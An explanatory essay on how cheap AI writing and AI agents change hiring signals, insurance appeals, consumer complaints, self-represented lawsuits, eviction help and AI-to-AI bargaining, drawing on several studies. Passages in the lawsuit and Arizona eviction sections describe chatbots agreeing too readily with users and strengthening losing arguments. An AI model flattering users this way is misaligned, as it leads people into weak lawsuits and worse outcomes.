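Suppose a tailored letter raises a programmer's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points, and the job is worth $60 to them after allowing for their time. The letter is then worth $12 to them. A skilled programmer quickly sees what the employer needs and can write it with $5 worth of time, while a weaker one would need $20 worth. Only the skilled programmer writes the letter, so the employer can treat it as a sign of skill. When AI makes the letter almost free, both programmers send one, and the employer can no longer use it to judge skill.

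Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small programming jobs and write a short proposal for each. Bids in their sample were between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal matched the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took more effort and predicted who would finish the job. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

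Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and loses by simulating the pre-AI market without the information in workers' proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

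Able workers lost so much because employers were left with little besides price to judge applicants by, and better programmers tended to charge more. Reputation scores and other profile details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak applicants only because employers could no longer tell them apart. If tailored letters had mostly reflected who could afford a career coach, losing them as a signal would have been fairer and done less harm.

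These hiring shifts come from a model that isolates the effect of losing the signal and leaves out other effects of AI, such as making programmers more productive. *Signaling in the Age of AI (2025)*, which also uses data from Freelancer.com, agrees that cover letters became less informative but found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages changed. This is partly compatible with the simulation, in which the number of hires fell by only 1.5% while the mix of people hired changed. But the two studies seem to disagree about how well other information can replace a letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns that the harm could be greater in markets with fewer credible alternatives, whereas Galdin and Silbert found that the alternatives were already poor on this platform.

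Employers can also change what they look for. In field experiments described in *Labor market signals (2026)*, AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

The same could happen to legal threats. A landlord who receives a letter from a tenant's lawyer can infer that someone with experience thought the case worth pursuing. A letter from a free AI advocate is much weaker evidence of that, because any tenant can send one, whatever the merits. Landlords might respond by ignoring all such letters until a court date, which would hurt tenants with strong cases most. Those tenants' advocates would need to send evidence that tenants with weak cases couldn't produce, such as dated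 photographs of a broken heater and the landlord's replies to earlier complaints.

### Insurance denials and appeals

AI advocates could work out better in health insurance than in housing, because much of what an insurer loses on a successful appeal goes directly to the patient. An imaginary insurer denies 1,000 claims of $1,000 each in a year, 400 of them wrongly. Appeals are tedious, so only 20 patients appeal, and 16 win. If every patient with a denied claim had an AI advocate and appealed, and the reviewers judged correctly, 400 would win and the insurer would pay out $400,000 instead of $16,000.

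If each appeal costs the insurer $100 to review, its costs rise by $482,000, or about $48 per policyholder. Even if it recovers all of this through higher premiums, policyholders as a group get back $384,000 in paid claims, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of premiums. The comparable figure for New York tenants, including the insurance value, was about 43 cents. If the insurer's own AI cut the cost of a review to $10, policyholders would get back 98 cents. They would also get better protection against large medical bills, which could easily be worth the remaining 2 cents. However, some people might no longer be able to afford the premium.

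An insurer that expects patients to challenge every wrongful denial might approve those 400 claims from the start, so patients get treatment sooner and without an appeal. But it could also demand more paperwork or use AI to defend its denials more aggressively. As in the contest model, if AI makes arguing easier for both sides equally, the odds may not change. The insurer could also exclude the treatment from next year's policies, which would leave even a well-argued appeal without a legal basis.

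Appeal statistics alone can't show which response to expect. In this example, only 40% of denials were wrong, but 80% of appeals succeeded before AI because patients with strong cases were more likely to appeal. After AI, the success rate fell to 40%, even though 25 times as many patients got their money. Predicting the effect of AI advocates on real insurers would require knowing how many of the denials patients now accept are wrong, how many of those an AI-written appeal would overturn, and whether insurers would then deny fewer claims or sell narrower policies.

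## Has AI helped people without lawyers so far?

As with health insurance, a well-written letter can recover money from a bank or lender. Americans can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency whose public database shows whether the firm granted relief. People began writing these complaints with ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, and the results are some of the best evidence so far on what AI does for people without lawyers.

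### Complaints to banks and lenders

In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 1.1 million complaints from 2015 to 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector scored it at least 99%. Almost none met that standard before ChatGPT, but 9.8% did by March 2024. Firms granted some kind of relief in 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those that a person probably wrote alone.

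That gap doesn't prove that AI helped, because people who use AI may differ from people who don't. So Shin and colleagues looked for factors that make someone more likely to use AI but shouldn't otherwise affect the firm's decision. They chose two features of the person's zip code: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, but both predicted AI use afterwards.

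With this method, they estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, give or take 2. The real uncertainty is probably larger. The two features predict AI use only weakly, so much of the precision must come from assumptions in the statistical model.

Their experiments are more convincing. ChatGPT rewrote 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, keeping the facts the same. Participants rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rewritten complaints scored about 0.3 points higher than the originals. For comparison, in an earlier test, complaints that had won money from firms scored about 0.5 points higher than those that hadn't.

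People who had worked in finance reacted the same way. When a third experiment kept the rewritten complaints to the same length as the originals, their advantage fell to 0.17 points. None of the participants was spending a real firm's money, but the experiments show that better writing alone can make a complaint more persuasive.

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer". They found that its users would otherwise have been less likely than average to get relief, and that early use was highest in areas where many residents don't speak English at home. These findings are encouraging, but they mostly concern the gap between consumers who write well and those who don't. The gap between consumers and banks narrows only if banks pay out more in total.

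The gains from AI-written complaints may not last as more people use AI. A polished complaint could stand out when fewer than one in ten was AI-written, but firms may stop giving weight to polish once nearly every complaint has it, as employers on Freelancer.com did with tailored proposals. A firm with a fixed budget for compensation might also have paid AI users at the expense of people who wrote their own complaints. The data end in March 2024 and don't record who handled each complaint, so they can't show how firms adapted.

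### More people are suing without a lawyer

Suing in US federal court is much harder than filling in a complaint form. The plaintiff has to explain why that court can hear the case, state facts that support a legal claim, and respond to the other side's motions. For about two decades, the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers held steady at about 11%, excluding cases brought by prisoners.

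Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, used records of more than 4.5 million cases to show that the share rose after 2022, reaching 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 a year before AI. *The New Pro Se*, the study of AI-style complaints mentioned earlier, found a similar rise and put the share at 22.3% in the last quarter of that fiscal year.

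Nearly all the growth came from people who sued. Shah and Levy found that cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. This limits what we can learn from the federal data about tenants and debtors, who are usually defendants. State courts handle most of their disputes. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, about 15 million state civil cases a year involve someone without a lawyer, or more than 350 for every self-represented case in federal court.

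Many of the new plaintiffs seem to be going to court for the first time. In *The New Pro Se*, 79% of complaints with signs of AI writing came from people who hadn't appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of other complaints. The evidence that they are poor is weaker. Courts waive the filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards.

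One newcomer, Nan Zhong, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, but none of the about 80 lawyers and legal organizations he approached would take the cases. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he and his son then drafted the complaints with AI, and they have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Zhong has no legal training and speaks English as a second language, but he is a software engineering manager at Google, so he lacked a willing lawyer rather than money.

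### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy say they haven't shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone in the country got access to ChatGPT on the same day, so there is no group without it to compare with.

The indirect evidence is still fairly strong. The growth is concentrated in cases where much of the work is telling a story clearly, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes. It is almost absent in patent and securities cases, which require sustained expertise. The number of self-represented cases exceeded its highest pre-AI level in all but six states, which makes a local explanation unlikely. *The New Pro Se* found no sudden jump when ChatGPT appeared, but the self-represented share, which had barely moved before, then began rising by about 3 percentage points a year. This is consistent with people gradually learning what AI could do.

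Both studies also looked for AI in the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on a random sample of 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers and probably overrepresents them, because lawyers often upload documents to the archive it came from. The 18% therefore applies to federal complaints in general, and the figure for self-represented litigants could be much higher.

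*The New Pro Se* examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs and scored each on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write that way without AI, so some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT. Among complaints that people wrote from scratch instead of on a court form, the share with high scores rose by about 14 percentage points. This method is easier to inspect than a commercial detector but makes more mistakes about individual complaints.

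Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other causes. Household debt was growing, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't pay for a lawyer. The response also cites the federal government's retreat from enforcement in 2025. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. People these agencies might have protected may have had to sue for themselves.

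The argument about debt doesn't fit the data well, because the growth was in people suing rather than being sued, and fewer of them needed a fee waiver. Hard times can still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure. The argument about enforcement fits better, because civil rights cases are among those that grew most and the largest annual increase came in 2025. But the share of self-represented cases had already risen to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, before the change of government, so enforcement can't explain all of the growth.

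The detector wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. This good result on legal documents helps answer Georgetown Law, which also doubts the detector because the study that found it accurate hadn't tested it on such documents. Georgetown's response wrongly describes the whole sample as the work of self-represented litigants. The detector may still miss AI text that someone has edited, which would make the true share higher than 18%.

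People may also use AI to write complaints they would have filed anyway. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one has been able to show whether AI is producing lawsuits that wouldn't otherwise exist. AI is probably responsible for a large part of the increase, but we can't tell from these data how large.

### What happens after they file

Getting into court has value even for people who lose, because a judge has to consider their grievance and the other side may have to answer it. But most people sue to get money or change someone's behavior, and there is much less evidence that AI has helped them do either.

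Shah and Levy looked at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and judgments against the self-represented party fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

Because there were many more cases, these similar percentages represent many more people. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, which is roughly 2,000 more a year. Dismissals rose by about 1,300 a quarter, or about two and a half for each extra settlement. The records don't show how much the settlements were worth or how many of these people would have hired a lawyer if AI hadn't existed. But some people probably got money they wouldn't have got before.

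AI could also have helped people even if their success rate stayed about the same. Suppose 100 people sued before AI and 20 got a settlement. With AI, the same 100 get 26 settlements, and another 80 people with weaker cases sue and get 15. The settlement rate rises only from 20% to 23%, although AI helped both groups. The rate would be the same if AI did nothing for the first group and the 80 newcomers got 21 settlements because their cases were slightly stronger. Court records alone can't show which of these happened.

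*The New Pro Se* compares complaints from the same period with and without signs of AI writing. The table covers civil rights cases and a broad category of cases under other federal statutes, and leaves out complaints on court forms.

| | Signs of AI writing | No signs of AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
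| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4%* | 8.4%* |

*The difference is not statistically significant.

The last row is based on very few cases. Only 47 of the AI-style complaints led to a clear judgment, so 6.4% means three wins. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, and the study's author, Or Cohen-Sasson, offers several explanations for it. AI makes it easier to file weak cases, and it may add citations without the specific facts a judge needs. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have told the same person not to sue.

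A defense lawyer told Law360 Pulse about opposing a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. The lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had hired an attorney.

But the comparison probably makes AI look worse than it is. It includes only cases that have ended, and AI-style complaints are more recent on average because AI use kept growing. If half of all cases are dismissed after four months and the other half settle after eighteen, the dismissal rate among ended cases is 50% for those filed two years ago but 100% for those filed six months ago, because none of the cases that will settle has ended yet. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following every case for 180 days, which may be one reason they found so little change.

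The scoring method also detects some AI users more easily than others. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a complaint is likely to get a high score, while one who uses AI to find the right law and then writes up the facts carefully may not. If careful users do better in court, some of AI's successes are counted as successes without AI.

The bank complaints and the lawsuits may also have had different results because good writing is most of what a person needs to complain to a bank but only the beginning of what they need to sue. A bank employee who reads a complaint can offer a refund on the spot. In court, the defendant has a lawyer who looks for flaws in the complaint, and the plaintiff has to keep responding for months.

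### Who pays for crowded courts

The new cases have brought a lot of extra work. Cases with a self-represented party now average 23.3 entries in the court's record of filings, orders and hearings in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. There are also more of these cases, and Shah and Levy found that the total number of these early entries per court was 158% higher by the second quarter of 2025.

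Judges and their staff do much of this work, at taxpayers' expense. They give self-represented litigants extra attention because courts must read those litigants' filings generously and check for a valid claim behind the mistakes. Opponents pay too, as lawyers who defend employers have complained. A plaintiff pays a $405 filing fee, or nothing with a waiver.

Other litigants don't seem to be waiting longer so far. Self-represented cases take about as long as they did before the pandemic. But Congress sets the number of federal judges and seldom adds many, and Shah and Levy report that current guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. If filings keep growing, waits will probably get longer, which would most hurt people who need money soon.

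Judges could keep up by spending less time on each case. If a judge has 20 hours a month for 40 new complaints, each one gets half an hour. With 72 complaints, an increase like the one since ChatGPT's release, each gets less than 17 minutes. A hopeless complaint loses nothing from a shorter reading, but a good one could suffer badly if its best fact is on page 30. Self-represented people with strong cases could therefore be hurt by the weak cases that AI encouraged others to file.

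Georgetown Law objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden, and points out that companies also use AI to file debt collection cases in bulk. The federal figures give this objection some support, because lawyers have contributed at least as much to the growth in paperwork as people without them. Cases with lawyers on both sides also produce more paperwork than before, with 22.5 early entries per case, up from 18.2. These cases are about five times as common as self-represented ones, so that small increase adds up to roughly 880,000 extra entries a year, compared with about 570,000 from self-represented cases. These totals assume that the courts whose records Shah and Levy could follow are typical, and an entry in a self-represented case may take more of a judge's time.

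Shah and Levy also worry that federal agencies will face more lawsuits than they can answer. That hasn't clearly happened. In *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented plaintiffs fell in both Social Security and immigration cases, where the opponent is usually the government.

### Online help for tenants in Arizona

A randomized trial of an eviction website in Arizona avoided many of these problems, and it is the nearest thing to a test of an AI advocate in housing court. Tenants received a link to the site, where they could look up their case, check for possible defenses, sign up for text reminders, download arguments to make in court, and have an answer or counterclaim filled in automatically.

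The site was a serious attempt to help. Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies* describes how law student Daniel Bernal and his team tested early versions with evicted tenants, worked out the legal steps with housing attorneys, and translated all of the content into Spanish.

Tenants who received the link were no more likely to come to court and got no better results, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025). With the link, Hispanic tenants became more likely to face a court order removing them from their homes, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to have the landlord drop the case. *Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019), a dissertation that seems to describe the same trial, also reports that tenants offered the help were more likely to owe their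 landlords money.

The researchers attribute this to the website encouraging people to fight when they would have done better to settle. Before the trial, Hispanic tenants had better results than others, perhaps because they tended to respond to an eviction notice by paying or making a deal. Corporate landlords also dropped more cases than other landlords, which suggests many of them used the court mainly to collect rent. A tenant who might have agreed to a payment plan may instead have filed a defense that was too weak to win, and the landlord may have retaliated by pressing for eviction.

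This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it, because differences between groups of tenants can arise by chance, especially if researchers compare many groups. As with the offers of free lawyers, many tenants may also never have used the help.

The website almost certainly had no generative AI, since the trial seems to have taken place before 2020. If a tenant has no real defense, a good AI advocate could advise offering the landlord a payment plan, which the website apparently couldn't do. But an AI that agrees too readily with its user could make the same mistake more often than the website did, and write a more convincing version of the losing argument.

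### The trial in Los Angeles

Researchers still need to run a trial that gives some people an AI advocate at random and follows their court cases. The most relevant work is in Los Angeles, where about 92% of landlords but only 14% of tenants had lawyers in eviction cases in 2023. More than half of the tenants never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment.

Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a randomized trial there. Help for tenants is scheduled from April to September 2026, and the trial is due to end in December 2027. The researchers will measure how many tenants file an answer, find a lawyer, lose by default, have their case dismissed or receive an order to leave. The trial appears to be the one that Stanford describes as testing clearer paper notices, text reminders and free online access to court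 documents, so it probably won't measure the effect of AI.

The same team plans to test three AI tools next. One will use tenants' answers about their situation to direct them to suitable legal help, and another will help the two sides settle their dispute online. The third will help court staff find legal errors in a landlord's case before the court enters a default judgment. Because the court will use this tool, it could protect tenants who never ask anyone for help, whom an AI advocate can't help. There may be many such tenants in Los Angeles.

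## When AI agents bargain with each other, does the stronger model win?

If a tenant and a landlord both use AI to negotiate, the outcome may depend on who has the better model. Court records don't show who negotiated through AI, so researchers have set up markets and bargaining games in which AI agents deal with each other. Most of these agents haggle over a price, and what each side gets if there is no deal is fixed in advance. The experiments show how a model affects the share of the surplus that goes to the person it represents, but not whether a stronger model would win more often in court.

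### An office market run by AI

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each had $100 to spend. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

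Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Nobody knew that the models differed. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

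Because a lottery assigned the models, Anthropic could compare how the same person or item did with each one.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points* |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.2* |

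*Not statistically significant.

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer negotiated it down to $35.

These are selected examples, and the table shows averages, so press claims that the stronger model won every time are wrong. Anthropic also warns that its estimates of the price effects may be too high, because they include only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as haggled better. The raw averages exaggerate the effect even more. Items sold for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates for the same item, so much of it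 probably reflects differences in which items were sold.

These estimates imply that if both sides moved from Haiku to Opus, the average price would rise by only 23 cents, because the buyer's saving of $2.45 would offset most of the seller's gain of $2.68. As with the lawyers in New Jersey's pay disputes, most of the price advantage came from having something the other side lacked, so it would largely disappear if everyone had the same model.

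### Would people notice a worse agent?

After the trading, participants rated their results from all four markets without knowing which market was real or which model they had in each. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split not significantly different from chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off.

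The 11 people weren't necessarily mistaken, because they ranked whole bundles of goods. Someone might reasonably prefer the bundle with a lamp they loved, even if their agent overpaid for it by $3. With only 28 people, the survey could also easily have missed a real preference for Opus. If 61% of all users would prefer their Opus results, as in this sample, a survey would need well over 100 people to detect that reliably.

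But the worry is reasonable, because real customers would have much less information than these participants. A person who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see the market in which it sold for $65. People who never find out that their agent did badly have no reason to switch to a better one.

The market was also unusually friendly. The traders were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and one told Claude that it was important to be thought of as nice. Nobody tried to trick the other side's agent into revealing the highest price it would pay, as a company might.

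Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment in which employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its principal would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did.

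However, people missed out on the best possible books mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. The trading went well. A longer conversation with the agent might therefore help a user more than a better model would, and it takes time rather than money.

### What a weak model costs buyers and sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. The main measure was the price reduction rate, the percentage by which the final price fell below retail. If a $1,000 laptop sells for $940, the rate is 6%.

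When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators in the experiment, buyers got an average of 6.1% off. Buyers with weaker models got 3% to 5% off, so they paid about 1% to 2% more in total. When sellers had the weaker model, buyers got 11% to 17% off, and sellers took in 7% to 14% less.

Those last figures are percentages of the sale price, and the effect on profit would be much larger. Suppose the laptop cost the seller $800. At $940 the profit is $140, but a 14% lower price reduces it to less than $10.

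In most consumer deals, though, the customer is more likely than the business to have the weaker model. The extra 2% a customer might pay is $20 on a $1,000 laptop and $8,000 on a $400,000 house. These estimates come from just 39 product and budget combinations in which every pair of models reached a deal, so they leave out the harm from deals that failed.

Weak models also made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some agents paid more than the retail price after telling the seller how much they could spend. Someone with such an agent could be worse off than someone who haggled for themselves.

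Not every result favored people with more money. Zhu and colleagues found that agents with generous budgets bargained less hard than those with tight budgets. They tended to accept the first affordable price, and their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller. Part of this difference arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can complete a purchase only at a discount.

### Better models raise the floor faster than they close the gap

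The weak models in that experiment are now very old. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with mostly newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

Each company's weakest, middle and best models negotiated against copies of themselves. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money. The rate was 0.6% for the middle models and zero for the best. Nearly all the failures came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. A mid-tier model from 2026 would therefore protect its user from money-losing deals almost as well as the best one.

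The stronger model still got a larger share of the surplus. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share.

| | Seller has GPT-5-mini | Seller has GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer has GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Whether buying or selling, the stronger model got more for its side than the weaker one did against the same opponent. When both sides used the same OpenAI model, deals favored the seller. Giving the buyer the stronger model reduced that advantage and produced the most balanced deals, so the balance doesn't mean that stronger models are fairer. GPT-5.2 did especially well as a seller, partly because it held out longer.

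A buyer using the stronger model got 17 percentage points more of the surplus than a buyer using the weaker model against it. In the $10,000 consumer claim, where cheap advocates on both sides would shrink the surplus, those 17 points would be worth only about $85. Cheap advice doesn't shrink the surplus in an ordinary sale, so in Muthoo's example of a house sale with £20,000 to divide, the same 17 points would be worth £3,400.

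Better haggling could therefore matter much more when people buy a house or negotiate a salary than when they settle a lawsuit.

### When the strongest models disagree about how to bargain

It is less clear which model is stronger when the two sides use models from different companies. Liang and Xu also had the best model from each of three companies negotiate with the other two. Google's Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured only 27% as a seller.

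When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the surplus, which suggests that the model is a very weak seller. Someone choosing an agent by its scores on general tests could easily miss this. The results show that models of roughly the same rank can differ greatly in how well they bargain. Liang and Xu matched only the companies' best models with each other, so the results don't show that a small model from one company can beat a large one from another.

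The split depended even more on how patient the agents were told to be. In some negotiations, one side's payoff lost 10% of its value with each extra round, while the other side's lost 60%. Buyers got 40% of the surplus when they were the impatient side and 71% when the seller was. Standard bargaining theory predicts about 13% in the first case and 91% in the second.

Being in a hurry therefore reduced a side's share, but by much less than theory predicts. With all nine models, the split was closer to half. This is encouraging for people who need money soon, as long as future agents don't become better at exploiting impatience.

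Liang and Xu also point out that a person can tell an agent to bargain as though it were patient, whatever the person's real circumstances. Since a round of AI negotiation takes seconds, the person may lose nothing by doing this. But in the experiment, each agent had exact information about how patient the other was supposed to be. A landlord who knows that a tenant needs money by Friday has little reason to believe an agent that acts as if there were no deadline.

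When GPT-5.2 used more reasoning effort, it reached agreement faster, but the split didn't change significantly. Both sides seem to have had the same reasoning setting, though, so this doesn't show what happens when only one side uses extra reasoning.

### People who gained without using AI

Some bargaining can make both sides better off, so an agent has more room to help its principal without hurting the other party. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhu), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Players valued the colors differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, but they didn't know each other's valuations.

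Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser suggested moves the player could change, a coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a delegate moved on the player's behalf. All three used the same model, and players could ignore the AI on any turn.

Groups with access to the delegate achieved about 62% of the maximum possible gains, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. The adviser and coach made no clear difference. People tended to prefer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, while the AI proposed larger trades that created more value.

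Players who never used the delegate to make an offer also seemed to benefit. They gained 21.6% more than players in the games without AI, and slightly more than the players who used the delegate. If this effect is real, a capable agent can improve the deals available to everyone in the game.

The evidence for it is weak. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and missed it by more after a correction for testing several groups. Players also chose whether to use the AI, so the ones who didn't may simply have been better traders. Zhu and colleagues think this self-selection explains at least part of the result. In the adviser games, the AI's accepted offers were about as good, yet players who made their own offers gained nothing extra.

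The experiment also shows that some people won't use an agent even when everyone has one. In each type of game, between 28% and 38% of players never used the AI to make an offer. When asked what kind of help they would like in future, 44% chose the adviser and only 19% the delegate. Many wanted to stay in control, even though only the delegate seemed to improve results.

### The same agent with different instructions

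People can also get unequal results from identical agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides were dividing a $4,000 surplus.

Each person wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in as many practice negotiations as they liked. They earned a bonus based on how much of the surplus their agents won. This gave everyone the same goal, so differences in what people wanted shouldn't have affected the results.

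The results still varied at least as much as when people haggled directly. The agents didn't know personal characteristics of the people who wrote their instructions, such as gender and personality, but these characteristics explained about 17% of the variation. The wording of the instructions explained about 63%. Some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goal, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency".

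Some differences between groups were the reverse of those in human negotiations. A person who is bad at haggling may therefore be good at instructing an agent, and vice versa. AI could change who is at a disadvantage without making the disadvantage smaller.

*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas and colleagues, seems to contradict Anthropic's Project Deal. The paper found that better models made "not much of a difference", while Project Deal found that the model mattered more than the instructions, which had no significant effect. Sellers who asked Claude to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect wasn't significant after adjusting for this. Buyers who gave Claude the same instruction didn't pay less, either.

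The two experiments tested different things. Anthropic compared its largest and smallest models, which may have been further apart than the ones Imas and his colleagues tried. It also looked only at how aggressive the instructions were. Instructions for selling a car could also cover the opening price, the size of each concession and when to walk away.

Aggression may also have drawbacks that cancel out its benefits. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from around the world competed to write instructions for AI negotiators. Warm agents generally did well, while dominant agents were better at claiming a large share of the value. According to Liang and Xu, the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results.

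Another explanation is that Claude did the interviewing in Project Deal. Participants only had to answer questions, and their answers shaped the agent's instructions, whereas the people selling the Camry had to write a strategy themselves. If that explains the difference, an AI that asks good questions could remove much of the disadvantage of people who write poor instructions. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people both methods. (Project Swap can't settle the matter, because Anthropic wrote the instructions that it varied.)

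Unequal skill at writing instructions would favor people and companies that negotiate often. A company that rents out 1,000 apartments can pay a specialist to spend a week testing instructions for lease negotiations and reuse them with every tenant. If a week of work costs $5,000, that is $5 per apartment. A tenant who negotiates one lease a year would have to learn the same skill for a single deal, unless their agent came with good instructions.

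None of this shows that bargaining through AI is less equal than bargaining without it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose predictably, but leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequality. *Agentic Interactions* makes the most direct comparison and finds that outcomes vary about as much as in human bargaining, or slightly more. But its human negotiators were ordinary participants facing each other, so the comparison doesn't cover a tenant who now faces a professional negotiator alone. That tenant could still do much better with an imperfect agent.

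### Users who stay involved

Time and attention may matter as well. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in seven bargaining games. Both sides used the same model, but in some games one side's agent could also consult a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6, who had to approve the final deal.

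The side with the user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was about half as large when the agent talked to the user only at the start, and there was none when the user just sent messages like "I'll leave it to you". The gain was largest, at 36%, in simple haggling over a price. It disappeared in two games where the sides divided several kinds of items and could both benefit from a good trade.

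This suggests that people who have time to guide their agents will do better than people who don't. But the simulated user was GPT-5.6, and a real user may be less helpful. For some agents, GPT-5.6 may have acted as a second, stronger negotiator on the same side. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19% from having a user, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which is not statistically significant. If better models generally need less guidance, the advantage of having spare time will shrink as models improve.

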